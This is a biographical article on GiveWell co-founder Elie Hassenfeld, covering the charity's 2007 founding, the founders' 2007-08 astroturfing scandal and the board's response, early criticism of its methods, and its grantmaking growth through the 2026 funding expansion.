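# Elie Hassenfeld: from hedge fund analyst to co-founder and chief executive of GiveWell

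## Education, Bridgewater and the founding of GiveWell

Elie Hassenfeld is the chief executive of GiveWell, a US nonprofit that researches which charitable programs do the most good per dollar and directs donors' money to them. He founded it in 2007 with Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at the Connecticut hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Hassenfeld said in Rational Reminder's *Episode 372*, a 2025 podcast interview, that GiveWell directed about $395 million in 2024. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion.

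Hassenfeld himself is the main source for his life before 2006. He told the story at length to the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein in *What Does It Mean to Give Well?* (2025), about twenty years after most of it happened. Much of what he says about GiveWell's beginnings can be checked against documents and press reports from 2007, but very little of what he says about his studies can.

### From the Talmud to Bridgewater

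Hassenfeld grew up in the suburbs of Boston, the son of two lawyers. After high school he spent about a year studying nothing but the Talmud, a compendium of Jewish thought from roughly the sixth century. He told Klein that this was his first really challenging intellectual experience. He often could not understand the text but was drawn to it anyway, and he learned from it how hard it is to know anything. At Columbia University he majored in religion and kept studying Talmud for several hours a day outside his courses. He considered making a career of it but decided it was the wrong fit.

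An internship at a law firm convinced Hassenfeld not to go to law school. He also interned at a small company that sold research to the big banks. The company was still working out how to succeed, so it gave him, a 21-year-old student, a lot of room to try things. He liked being needed, and he looked for jobs in finance when he graduated in 2004.

Few firms called him back. Bridgewater was then little known, and everyone he asked told him to join a famous investment bank instead. But his interviewers at Bridgewater spent an hour discussing his senior thesis on martyrdom in medieval Islam, Judaism and Christianity, and he took the job. Bridgewater lists him as an alumnus who worked there from 2004 to 2007. In the spring of 2007, Karnofsky wrote in *The veil of secrecy is lifted. Ladies, the race is on*, a post on GiveWell's blog, that Hassenfeld had a bachelor's degree from Columbia and had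 spent three years at a hedge fund. This outline is well supported, but the accounts of the thesis interview and the internships come from Hassenfeld himself.

Hassenfeld valued the open disagreement at Bridgewater. Colleagues said what they believed without worrying much about how they said it or how others would feel. The company reminded him of a university because people dressed plainly and argued about ideas. He concedes that the culture was not ideal for many, and that those who disliked it moved on. As a junior employee, he could tell his boss, one of the heads of the company, that the boss was wrong, and the boss would listen. This boss may have been Greg Jensen, whom GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* describes as the former supervisor of both founders and one of GiveWell's major financial supporters.

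Karnofsky described the firm similarly in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quest for the Best* (2007). He said Bridgewater had taught him the value of "no men", clever and critical people who constantly tell you what you are doing wrong.

### Testing a rule on the past

The other lesson was about evidence. Investors can backtest an idea, which means checking how it would have performed on historical prices. Hassenfeld gave Klein an example that he said was made up, in which railway stocks fall when oil prices rise because higher fuel costs hurt railways' results. An analyst can find each past rise in the oil price and check whether a bet against railway stocks would have made money.

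If the rule fails the backtest, the analyst can easily adjust it. Perhaps oil has to rise by at least a tenth before the effect appears, or perhaps the fall comes three months later. Each change sounds reasonable, and sooner or later one of them makes the backtest look good. But the analyst has then chosen the rule because it matches those particular years, so the match is no longer much evidence about next year.

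If each worthless trading rule has a 5 percent chance of looking profitable on past data by luck, an analyst who tests twenty unrelated ones has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent winner (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Analysts usually guard against this by fixing the rule first and then testing it on years they didn't use to choose it. Bridgewater had a clear reason to care, because a firm that bets on a worthless rule tends to lose money.

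A charity can repeat the mistake of the adjusted backtest without being dishonest. For example, a tutoring program might track attendance, grades, confidence and test scores, then tell donors about whichever one improved. The charity would be choosing its measure after seeing the results.

A second problem, which a backtest does not quite capture, is that test scores might have risen without the program, even if the charity had chosen that measure in advance. Schools across the city may have been improving, or the keenest children may have signed up. Karnofsky encountered this problem in his early search for a charity, when one or two groups offered him rising test scores as proof. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he had learned in finance to test several explanations for an event against each other, and he was unhappy that the charities had not ruled out causes other than their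 own work. The remedy is to compare participants with similar people whom the program did not reach.

Nobody loses money on a bet when a charity is wrong about its own effectiveness. Donors do not receive the service, so they cannot easily tell whether it worked, and the people who run the charity have good reason to want it to continue.

### The giving group of 2006

Hassenfeld met Karnofsky at Bridgewater through a mutual friend. By his account, they realized that they were young, had few expenses and were saving money, and in the summer of 2006 they and a few others agreed to work out where each would give a few thousand dollars by the end of the year. GiveWell's blog post *Announcing the Clear Fund* (April 2007) also dates the project's goal to that summer, in August 2006. The group had eight members, all Bridgewater co-workers according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. One was Bob Elliott,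 who later sat on GiveWell's board.

Hassenfeld's version leaves out that Karnofsky had started earlier. The fullest record is *The Case for the Clear Fund*, the business plan that GiveWell's founders published in April 2007. It describes Karnofsky's dealings with the Children's Aid Society, a New York charity. These began in July 2005, more than a year before the group met. He gave the society $10,000 that year and kept asking for evidence that its programs worked.

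The group wanted to ask charities what they did with donors' money and what evidence there was that it helped people. By its count, the United States had 50,505 charities with budgets above $1 million in health, education and human services alone, too many to ask them all. So each member picked one problem, such as malaria, microfinance or diarrheal disease, and looked at the charities working on it. The journalist Marc Gunther (2015) writes in *Giving Well* that they approached about 60 charities.

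Hassenfeld took the topic of water in Africa, which he knew almost nothing about. He remembers reading academic papers on diarrhea at two or three in the morning one night in about December 2006, and he regards that as the moment he knew what he wanted to work on. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gave a similar account a year later, reporting that Hassenfeld had been spending nights and weekends on ways to save lives in Africa and wanted to know why more charities did not promote oral rehydration therapy, a very cheap treatment for the dehydration that makes severe diarrhea deadly.

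GiveWell's founders wrote in the plan that severe diarrhea killed about 1.6 million children a year, although it was preventable and curable. Some charities supplied clean water, others built latrines and taught hygiene, and others handed out purification tablets and rehydration salts. The group found no agreement on which of these saved the most children for the money.

When Hassenfeld telephoned water charities and asked what his money would buy, he was told that $20 would give a child water for life. He asked how that worked, including whether the charity dug wells, whether they were still there a year later, and whether the water was clean. He told Klein that the conversation stalled at that point, and that the charity remarked that even its million-dollar donors did not ask such things. On Rational Reminder he added that a large package arrived about a week later. It contained academic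 papers, data reports, a 25-page annual report that was almost entirely photographs of children, and a rehydration product of the kind he had been reading about.

In 2007 the founders wrote that charities rarely heard such detailed questions "even from multi-million dollar donors", which supports the million-dollar remark. The $20 promise lacks similar support from the time. None of the charities' replies reproduced in the plan's appendix comes from a water charity.

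The replies that do appear there illustrate the general point. When asked for a more detailed budget, Save the Children answered that 91 percent of its spending went to program work. Boys and Girls Harbor, a New York youth charity, was asked for hard evidence that its programs worked and sent back its four-star rating from Charity Navigator, a website that then graded charities on their finances. International Medical Corps' representative was friendlier, admitting that the answers would take research and asking for patience.

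Hassenfeld now says that a charity accused Karnofsky of spying for a rival after he asked how much it spent in each country. GiveWell's 2007 account differs. In it, Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft surgery, accused Karnofsky of running a scam and misrepresenting himself as acting for his employer. Smile Train's president also asked him more than once whether he was "with" a certain other person, which may explain the later version about spying. Both accounts come from GiveWell's side of the dispute.

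### Why overhead could not settle it

The 91 percent and the four stars did not measure whether the programs worked. A charity's overhead ratio is the share of its spending that goes to administration and fundraising rather than to programs. Hassenfeld allows that it can help a donor spot a scam, but it is no guide to a program's results. He gives the example of a charity that spends every dollar on digging wells that fall into disrepair within a year.

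Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Two charities each receive $100,000, and a well costs $5,000 to dig. The first charity spends $95,000 digging 19 wells, of which two still work after five years. The second spends $75,000 digging 15 wells and $25,000 on an office that inspects and repairs them, and 12 still work after five years. If the office is counted as administration, the first charity has 5 percent overhead and the second has 25 percent. Yet the first spent $50,000 per working well, while the second spent about $8,300.

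That last pair of numbers is a crude measure of cost-effectiveness, the good a program does per dollar. A better measure would count the children kept alive, because the well is only a means to that end. For disease programs, the founders ideally wanted to know how many people were alive and functioning, per dollar per year, who would otherwise have been killed or debilitated. They admitted they would never have an exact figure. Charities seldom collected the data, and almost none had compared the people they served with a similar group they had not served.

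Estimating what an additional donation would achieve was a further problem. A charity's average cost per life saved can make it look too expensive if its fixed costs are already paid and it could expand cheaply. The average can also make a charity look too good if it is short of something other than money. For example, a program that pays local doctors will stop growing when it runs out of doctors to hire, however much donors give.

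In 2007 the founders also declined to compare different kinds of benefit. They would compare a malaria charity with a tuberculosis charity, since both aim to prevent deaths, but would let donors choose between preventing deaths and creating jobs.

Charity Navigator's ratings were not even useful for shortening the list, because it gave its top mark to 1,277 charities, 562 of them in health, education and human services.

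### The Clear Fund

After several months the group put its findings on a website, givewell.net, with five recommended charities. The founders described it as "barely a start". They had considered running the project like Wikipedia, with many small contributions from strangers, but gave up the idea as they saw how complex the problems were and how little usable information anyone had.

They had also noticed that members who offered larger donations heard back faster and learned more. Even so, it took Karnofsky 18 months and $11,000 of his own money to feel that he understood what evidence the Children's Aid Society had. The two founders therefore created a charity, the Clear Fund, so that they could request information as a foundation rather than as small donors. It would invite charities to apply for grants, require detailed evidence from them, fund the strongest applicant in each cause,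 and publish the applications and its reasoning for other donors to read.

In March 2007, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Hassenfeld and Karnofsky took two weeks of vacation and wrote the business plan. They set out to raise $472,883 for the rest of the year. Of that, $350,000 was for grants ($50,000 for each of seven causes) and $62,883 was for their own pay and health benefits.

Accounts differ on how much they raised. The *Chronicle of Philanthropy* reported $325,000 in December 2007, including $10,000 from Karnofsky, with most of the rest from people at the investment company. GiveWell's *Our Story*, a page last updated in 2018, gives $300,000 from former co-workers. Hassenfeld, speaking from memory on *Rational Reminder*, thought it was about $100,000. The *Chronicle*'s figure is the most trustworthy because an outside reporter published it in the same year. It is also well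 short of the target, which would explain why the founders cut their plans to five causes and $140,000 in grants.

The idea behind the grants worked. In a revised version of GiveWell's *The Case for the Clear Fund* from later in 2007, the founders reported receiving more than 120 applications, nearly all more specific than anything they had obtained in months of asking questions the previous autumn.

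Hassenfeld now says that he and Karnofsky left Bridgewater and began full-time work in the summer of 2007. At the time, though, he planned only a leave of absence, from August through November, while Karnofsky announced that he would leave his job on April 27 and committed himself to the project indefinitely. By December Hassenfeld was GiveWell's program officer, on a salary of $65,000, and Bridgewater lists his employment there as ending that year. He had already explained the decision to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, saying that if the work took this much commitment and he wanted it to exist, "there's no way I can do it part time."

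## The 2007–08 misconduct and GiveWell's first decade

The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both featured GiveWell on December 20, 2007, and Karnofsky appeared on CNBC. In GiveWell's blog post *Bear with us* (2007), published that day, he asked people to be patient because it had only three staff to answer questions: himself, Hassenfeld and Teel Lidow. That month both founders were also promoting GiveWell on other people's websites without making clear who they were.

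Most of the evidence about the misconduct comes from GiveWell, which published a detailed list of the postings and a recording of the board meeting that followed. But according to GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2008), the board took legal advice and cut its discussion of staff performance from the recording. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the board weighed the two founders' conduct against each other.

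### What each founder posted

On December 30 Karnofsky asked the users of Ask MetaFilter, a question-and-answer forum, for help deciding where to donate. He posted as "geremiah", his middle name. A few minutes later he replied from a second account, "Holden0", with a link to GiveWell. He then returned as geremiah, praised GiveWell and marked Holden0's reply as the best one. According to Createquity (2008), a philanthropy blog, he also argued as geremiah with a site administrator, who saw through the trick. Faking spontaneous support in this way is usually called astroturfing.

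MetaFilter's users searched for more misconduct and found it. GiveWell later published what it calls a complete list of incidents, separated by founder and all from December 2007. Karnofsky had also posted twice on Lifehacker as "geremiah", first asking for a good charity and then linking to GiveWell. He had emailed ten bloggers in Lidow's name, recommending GiveWell as if he had no connection to it. He did not remember a comment by "Research24" on the Wall Street Journal's website, but he recognized the account and the language as his own. In seven more comments, he used his real name without clearly disclosing that he worked for GiveWell.

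Hassenfeld had also posted seven comments of that last kind, on the Wall Street Journal's website, Boing Boing, Marginal Revolution and a blog called Buzz Builder. He had written to one blogger from his personal email address without making his affiliation clear. Critics on GiveWell's blog objected that he had asked readers of Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, which charity was best, then recommended GiveWell after others had made suggestions. This resembles what Karnofsky did on MetaFilter, except that Hassenfeld posted under his own name.

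The list has only one comment by Hassenfeld under a false name. He posted it on MNSpeak.com as "Talia" on December 31, 2007, with a link to GiveWell. The name was his girlfriend's, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Maker Disciplines Second Founder for Deception* (2008), which cited a New York Times report. Hassenfeld declined to comment.

Hassenfeld posted the Talia comment under a false name on the same day that Karnofsky publicly apologized for doing the same. In *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing* (2007), Karnofsky wrote that he had been short of sleep and had wanted his comments to get a fair hearing instead of being dismissed as plugs. He described the ten emails as coming from "a handle that did not identify me", but left out that the name belonged to a colleague. In the discussion below the post, he told a MetaFilter moderator that he and Hassenfeld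 had written numerous other comments around the web "but have used our own names". The hour of the Talia comment is uncertain, so this may still have been true of Hassenfeld when Karnofsky wrote it.

### The board's response

The board met by conference call on January 3, 2008. It removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, fined him and made him a program officer, the same rank as Hassenfeld. In a statement GiveWell published on January 6, the directors called the misrepresentation "indefensible" and apologized for Karnofsky's actions. The original statement had no paragraph about Hassenfeld, and readers asked the next day what the board planned to do about him.

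Hassenfeld told the board about the Talia comment that same day, Monday, January 7. GiveWell's *Updated* (2008) reports the board's decision, announced on January 11, to fine him $5,000, keep him on as program officer and add a fifth paragraph to its statement to cover his case. When a reader asked about his other undisclosed comments, the chairman, Bob Elliott, replied that the board had dealt with them at its meeting and that there was no further punishment. The board therefore seems to have fined Hassenfeld only for the false name.

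GiveWell later wrote on a Q&A page that Karnofsky's fine was also $5,000. Both fines came out of salary and were about 8 percent of a year's pay. Karnofsky's fine paid for his own professional training, while Hassenfeld's went into grants. GiveWell also wrote there that both men were demoted, but this is wrong about Hassenfeld, who had been a program officer before the affair.

The board also began meeting every two weeks, required staff and directors to disclose their affiliation from then on, and offered refunds to everyone who had donated since December 1. It left the executive director's post empty. A committee of directors took over dealings with donors and watched the staff's work closely.

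Many critics thought this too lenient. Jeff Trexler, a professor of social entrepreneurship at Pace University, argued in a comment on the board's statement that GiveWell had responded to a serious breach by affirming the offender's value. He warned that people who discovered misconduct in future might conclude that complaining quietly to an organization's leaders would achieve nothing. Another commenter asked why poor judgment was acceptable in a program officer but not in an executive director. A third wanted an apology to DonorsChoose, Heifer International and Charity Navigator, which Karnofsky had disparaged in his undisclosed comments.

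Two of the directors, Elliott and treasurer Greg Jensen, knew both founders from Bridgewater and added a personal statement vouching for Karnofsky's honesty.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *GiveWell Board Member Seeks Advice About Internet Incident* (2008), the nonprofit consultant Tom Belford called Karnofsky immature and under-informed but thought he deserved a second chance for pushing charities to improve. The Hewlett Foundation, a possible funder, said it would wait and see. The blogger Kelly Kleiman, quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Should Donors Still Support GiveWell?* (2008), asked why Hewlett was even considering funding a group that judged charities on transparency but had itself been deceptive.

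Hewlett did fund GiveWell later that year. The damage to GiveWell's name lasted longer among people who knew it only from the scandal. Createquity's author met someone in the summer of 2008 who remembered GiveWell as "that thing that turned out to be a hoax". In *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?* (2011), a MetaFilter discussion, a moderator wrote that the site still examined links to GiveWell "very very closely". Other users admired the list of mistakes on GiveWell's website, which includes the affair. In an older version of the list, GiveWell pointed out that the founders had at least used their real first names in most of the comments. The current version adds that they left out their surnames and their connection to the organization.

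### Early objections to the method

Some critics doubted GiveWell's research for reasons unrelated to its honesty. Thomas Tighe, who ran Direct Relief International, a charity that ships medical supplies, objected that GiveWell measured a charity's ability to supply data rather than its effectiveness. Greg Simon, president of the medical research group FasterCures, wrote in a comment on GiveWell's blog that asking a hundred questions and seeing who sends an annual report fastest "really only measures receptionists".

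GiveWell's first selection process partly supports the objection. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the founders scanned the tax records of about 3,500 charities and asked more than 1,000 of them to fill out a survey. Only 310 replied. GiveWell invited 246 of those to apply for grants, and more than 130 did. A charity with excellent programs but nobody free to fill out forms would have dropped out before anyone looked at its results.

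Simon's second complaint was that counting the cost per life saved favors programs with quick results over research, such as work on an AIDS vaccine, whose benefits may be large but are years away. Karnofsky replied that research offered larger benefits and existing programs more certain ones, and that GiveWell had started with existing programs as a best guess. He defended ranking charities, saying that many donors have no time to study the evidence and reasonably want the opinion of someone who has, but he did not respond to the remark about receptionists.

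Karnofsky had written that Direct Relief and another charity, AmeriCares, appeared not to track their supplies after delivery. Erich Riesenberg, a persistent critic on the blog, objected that Direct Relief published detailed monthly reports of its shipments. Karnofsky had told him that other members of the group had asked for documentation and had generally heard that none was available. Elliott, replying to Riesenberg in January 2008, repeated GiveWell's general case against overhead ratios, which did not establish that Karnofsky's accusation was true. In *Disaster relief report published* (2011), GiveWell praised three charities, including Direct Relief, for describing their activities and spending clearly.

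In late 2007 GiveWell recommended four of the 19 charities that had applied for a grant to help disadvantaged New Yorkers find work. It planned to add a fifth, Vocational Foundation Inc., but had angered the charity by publishing a draft report that contained inaccurate information about it. Karnofsky told the Chronicle that the error was "inexcusable", but argued that GiveWell could learn from such mistakes because it worked in the open. GiveWell was still revising the report at the time of the article.

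GiveWell's top choice for saving lives in Africa, Population Services International, received $25,000. According to GiveWell, its staff believed at the time that the charity was about as cost-effective as the charity itself estimated. They studied aid charities in much more depth in 2009 and downgraded Population Services International in 2010. The original choice was close to what Tighe had described, since a charity that could produce a good estimate of its own results had ranked first.

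GiveWell eventually accepted much of this criticism. In its older list of mistakes, it wrote that in its first year it had focused on getting information from applicants, who found the process very burdensome for such small grants. Much of the information that mattered came from independent research. Its rule of one grant per cause also meant that the best of several weak anti-poverty applicants got as much as the best life-saving charity, while a strong runner-up among the life-saving charities got nothing.

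GiveWell's staff therefore reversed the order of work. They began with published studies to find promising kinds of program, then looked for charities that ran those programs and shared information freely, and only then sent them specific questions. This weakens Tighe's objection but does not remove it, because a charity still had to share information freely to be considered. GiveWell also admitted that a 2009 blog post on celebrated charities it did not recommend had made GiveWell sound sure that those charities did little good, when it lacked the information to judge.

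### Growth and Good Ventures

GiveWell spent several months of 2008 trying to attract donations and then decided that it was neglecting its research. It directed about $1.5 million to charities in 2010. In 2012 it directed about $9.6 million and had operating expenses of about $714,000, according to *Clear Fund Board of Directors*, the agenda for a GiveWell board meeting in April 2013.

In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation ended a program to improve information for donors, through which it had supported GiveWell, after research found that only about 3 percent of donors picked charities on performance. Charities had little reason to produce evidence of their performance, and Hassenfeld told Gunther in 2015 that most had "basically no thoughtful, analytical assessments of how well their programs are working".

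In 2011 GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had billions of dollars to give away. Good Ventures funded GiveWell's recommended charities, but the couple also wanted to know what else their money could do. Also in 2011, GiveWell started a second line of research, GiveWell Labs, to look for good uses of money that its usual criteria would exclude. It renamed this work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

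### The separation of 2017

The two kinds of research had little in common by then. GiveWell's recommended charities had to meet strict standards of evidence, transparency and cost-effectiveness, and be able to make good use of additional donations. Devex's *Why GiveWell is rethinking its approach* reported that GiveWell's staff investigated several candidates in 2015 and added none, because they thought they had already found most of the charities that qualified. Open Philanthropy was meanwhile looking into criminal justice reform, biosecurity and the risks of artificial intelligence. Nobody can run a trial to see whether a grant has prevented an engineered pandemic, so its staff had to rely much more on judgment.

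The two kinds of work also served different audiences. An ordinary donor who gives $500 on GiveWell's advice wants a recommendation that stands up to checking, while Tuna and Moskovitz could afford to back many uncertain projects in the hope that a few would succeed. Because one organization did both kinds of work, the public could easily mistake a speculative grant for a GiveWell recommendation.

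The founders divided the work along the same line. Hassenfeld ran the research on charities for GiveWell's donors, while Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy and began working on the risks of AI. Hassenfeld later said in Devex's *GiveWell is exploring giving opportunities that are more difficult to measure* that he considered his staff excellent at evaluating empirical research, but thought they had yet to show good judgment where less research was available.

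The separation took at least a year. The board was already discussing its details in June 2016, according to Rice's *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting*, a rough transcript by an outside observer. It also discussed raising each founder's salary from $150,000 to $175,000. GiveWell's *Minutes for the June 6, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017) list Tuna among the directors present, along with both founders. GiveWell announced the split six days later. Open Philanthropy became an independent organization under Karnofsky and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

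### Hassenfeld's titles

The records cited here do not show exactly when Hassenfeld rose from program officer to share the post of executive director with Karnofsky. The post was still vacant in September 2008, when the board made Karnofsky secretary again but declined to restore him as executive director, according to GiveWell's record of that month's *Clear Fund Board Meeting*. Karnofsky later introduced himself on the forum Less Wrong as "the co-Executive Director of GiveWell". The founders were probably sharing the post by April 2013, when GiveWell's staff proposed salaries of $110,000 for each of them and gave the board figures on what other Californian nonprofits paid their executive directors.

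Hassenfeld became sole executive director in June 2017, when Karnofsky, who had shared the post, gave it up. Hassenfeld still held that title in August 2020, when GiveWell's *Resolutions for Board Vote* (2020) called for the directors to vote on the "Executive Director" salary in his absence. An entry dated June 2021 in GiveWell's current list of mistakes refers to "our CEO", so he most likely became chief executive between those two dates.

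## Chief executive: growth, grantmaking and present responsibilities

Hassenfeld leads GiveWell, but other people investigate its grants and approve many of them. Most records from his years as sole head come from GiveWell or from Coefficient Giving, historically its largest donor. These records are reliable on money, job titles and formal rules. But GiveWell redacts its board papers, so outsiders can rarely tell who argued for a decision. Its figures for lives saved are its own staff's estimates.

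### Who decides on grants

According to the November 2026 version of GiveWell's *Our People*, Teryn Mattox leads the research team as chief research and program officer. Other executives run operations, finance and fundraising. GiveWell also has a director of grantmaking and separate teams that investigate malaria, vaccination, nutrition, water, livelihoods and new areas.

According to GiveWell's overview for applicants, researchers make an initial investigation and need approval from "leadership" before they look deeper. They need a second, conditional approval before GiveWell makes the grant. GiveWell says that, as of February 2026, research team leaders can approve grants under $1 million themselves. Under earlier rules, Hassenfeld had $500,000 a year for small grants of up to $250,000 each. GiveWell set aside $4.25 million a year for all such grants by senior staff, a small sum compared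 with the $216 million it directed in 2023.

None of these rules specifies who gives final approval to a large grant, but it is not usually the board. GiveWell's *Assorted updates* explains that in October 2022 the directors adopted a process for grants from money GiveWell holds, under which they approve individual grants only in rare circumstances. The details may have changed since, because the papers for GiveWell's October 2024 board meeting include another proposal on approving grants (GiveWell, 2024). When GiveWell recommends that Coefficient Giving fund a grant, Coefficient Giving can also refuse.

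Hassenfeld answers to the board for the whole organization, and the board reviews his performance every year. He is also GiveWell's public face and hosts many of its podcasts and webinars, where he mostly asks the questions and the researchers explain the grants. GiveWell announced that he was on the 2026 TIME100 Philanthropy list, Time magazine's selection of influential people in the field.

### Growth after a missed forecast

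GiveWell once expected to raise $1 billion in 2025. It raised $616 million, partly because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had cut back. In answers to directors' questions, GiveWell gave a median forecast of $250 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, $100 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025. It saw about a 25 percent chance that the figure would fall as low as $5 million in 2024 and 2025. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy settled on $300 million for the three years. GiveWell counted $100 million of it in each year, which was less than its forecast for 2023 but more than its forecast for 2025.

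With less money, GiveWell has to turn down more programs. It compares each program with a benchmark, the good it would do by giving the money to very poor people, and sets a threshold at some multiple of that benchmark. It aims to fund everything it finds above the threshold. With $1 billion, it had expected to fund programs at 6 times the benchmark. *Against Malaria Foundation* (2024), GiveWell's record of a grant for malaria nets, puts the threshold for GiveWell's top charities at 8 times the benchmark in December 2024.

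Other donors made up much of the difference. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026, attributes $516 million of the $616 million to individual donors, including family foundations. The total was 49 percent higher than in 2024. GiveWell now counts fewer of the gifts that donors send directly to charities, and it estimates that growth was about 54 percent on a comparable basis.

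The amount GiveWell directed to programs rose by only 8 percent, from $397 million to $427 million. GiveWell's operating expenses of $23 million explain very little of the gap between money raised and money directed. The gap is mainly due to timing, because GiveWell plans to start each year with enough money to cover all of that year's grants. It began 2025 with $413 million available, enough for nearly everything it approved, so it could keep most of the year's new donations for later grants.

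The $427 million is the amount GiveWell committed during the year, not the amount charities received. It includes the full value of grants that last several years. Some grants also depend on conditions, such as an agreement with a local government, and GiveWell may pay less if the recipient does not meet them.

The mix of programs GiveWell funded changed more than the total amount. Funding for its top charities' programs fell from $302 million in 2024 to $125 million in 2025, while funding for other programs rose from $95 million to $303 million. GiveWell attributes the change to what the top charities needed that year and says its opinion of their quality has not meaningfully changed. It made 128 grants to 67 organizations in 2025, up from 55 grants to 34 in 2024.

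GiveWell had 39 employees in 2020, about 60 in 2024 and 79 in mid-2025, according to its *2025 CEO Compensation Review* (2025). By November 2026, its website listed about 120. The research team alone grew from 38 members to 79 in the two years to July 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

GiveWell's staff proposed aiming to keep operating spending at or below 10 percent of funds directed. In 2025 the share was about 5 percent. The compensation review tests the limit against a pessimistic scenario for 2027, with 125 staff, a $40 million budget and only $360 million directed. The review gives the resulting share as 10 percent, but these figures put it slightly over 11. GiveWell has nearly reached that staff size a year early, though its grants have also grown far beyond the level in the scenario.

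### The foreign aid cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the US government froze aid payments and ended many projects. In GiveWell's December webinar, *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), Hassenfeld said that the United States had been giving about $12 billion a year in health aid, about a fifth of the world total, and that he thought roughly half of the US funding might be cut. In Malawi, clinicians and officials had told him that they were cutting back preventive visits to remote communities and scrambling to maintain HIV testing and treatment.

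GiveWell approved 25 grants, worth $53 million, in direct response during its 2025 reporting year. This was about an eighth of the money it directed that year, and less than 1 percent of the $6 billion a year that Hassenfeld feared would disappear. Two-thirds of the $53 million went to preventing and treating malaria, and most of the rest to treating severe malnutrition and syphilis. GiveWell bought medical supplies, paid for programs and advisers, and guaranteed some payments. In a podcast that month, GiveWell (2025) credited funding guarantees with keeping malaria prevention campaigns on track.

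The cuts also made it harder to find out where help was needed. The US aid agency had supported the systems that record how many people receive HIV tests and treatment. Dilhan Perera, a GiveWell researcher, said the main US program on HIV would normally have released its figures for the first half of the year by August. They were still missing in December. The cuts had directly affected many of the people GiveWell would have asked for information.

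Alex Bowles, who leads GiveWell's work on malaria nets, said the team had paused its investigation of net campaigns that might have reached about 2 million young children. The team wanted to be ready for larger funding gaps left by the US government, but much of that funding came back, and the pause delayed the campaigns. Bowles still thought the decision had been right, given what the team knew, and called it a painful trade-off.

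Hassenfeld described the same problem for GiveWell as a whole, which could either move money quickly to people who plainly needed it or wait until it was confident the money would do a great deal of good. The size of the response suggests it leaned toward waiting. In the first half of 2026 it made about $50 million more in grants to fill gaps left by the cuts, including in family planning and HIV treatment.

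### The expansion of 2026

The decline in Coefficient Giving's support reversed abruptly. On December 8, 2025, its board agreed to set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and GiveWell announced the commitment later that month. In July 2026 the funder raised the amount to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state".

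Four months later, Coefficient Giving's Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the $1 billion for 2026, the commitments total $4.5 billion over three years.

Reid explains that Tuna and Moskovitz, who provide the money through Good Ventures, want to give faster. They also expect other donors to put much more into global health in the coming years. Those donors may fund the cheapest ways to save lives, so a dollar should do more good now than later. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums.

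Reid accepts that more money will make GiveWell's least effective grants less cost-effective. GiveWell had already lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times the benchmark earlier in 2026, and estimated that this might allow about $90 million in additional grants that year. It estimates that most of the programs it funds are well above the threshold.

It is less clear how quickly GiveWell can use the money. By November 30, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, worth about $373 million, well under half of the $1 billion for that year. The rest may carry over, as money from earlier commitments has. GiveWell also has other donors, and in its collection of blog posts, *Looking Ahead to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools*, it forecasts more than $1 billion in total grants for 2026.

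In *$3.5 Billion in New Commitments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures*, GiveWell estimates that it could use at least $9 billion for malaria over six years, and more than $20 billion for other global health and development programs. GiveWell was trying to raise at least $7 billion more from donors at the time, and the estimate depends on programs it has yet to investigate.

### Malaria money that GiveWell grants itself

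Part of the new money will go through the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs. In late October the board of the Global Fund (2026) approved the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a way to collect and spend extra money reserved for malaria. It will concentrate on the countries where malaria is worst, fewer than the Global Fund's regular grants cover, and will support only programs that meet GiveWell's threshold.

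The first installment is nearly $55 million, for work African countries have already prioritized. On November 30, the Global Fund (2026) said it expected its board to approve the money in mid-December.

Gavi, an international alliance that supports vaccination in lower-income countries, has also announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine program. GiveWell's largest grant before 2026 was $96.3 million, according to its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*.

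The $2 billion for malaria also changes who makes the decisions. Until now, GiveWell has recommended grants for Coefficient Giving to make. Coefficient Giving could refuse, and it generally paid the charities directly. Under the new arrangement, Coefficient Giving will give the malaria money to GiveWell, which will make the grants.

This removes an outside check on individual grants. The Global Fund's board still has to approve the first accelerator money, but GiveWell can also grant malaria money to other organizations. If GiveWell's board still rarely votes on individual grants, its staff will make most of those decisions. Hassenfeld will be responsible for far more money than before, even if he approves few of the grants himself.

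### What a malaria net costs

Reid describes a $62.6 million grant to the charity Malaria Consortium for net campaigns in Nigeria's Abia, Borno and Kogi states and the Federal Capital Territory. The campaigns will distribute more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets to protect over 27 million people, which works out to at most about $3.91 per net or $2.32 per person.

Neither figure is the cost of saving a life, because most of those 27 million people would have survived without a net. To estimate the cost per life saved, GiveWell's researchers need to know how many people would otherwise die of malaria and how many of those deaths the nets would prevent. They also have to allow for nets that someone else would have supplied.

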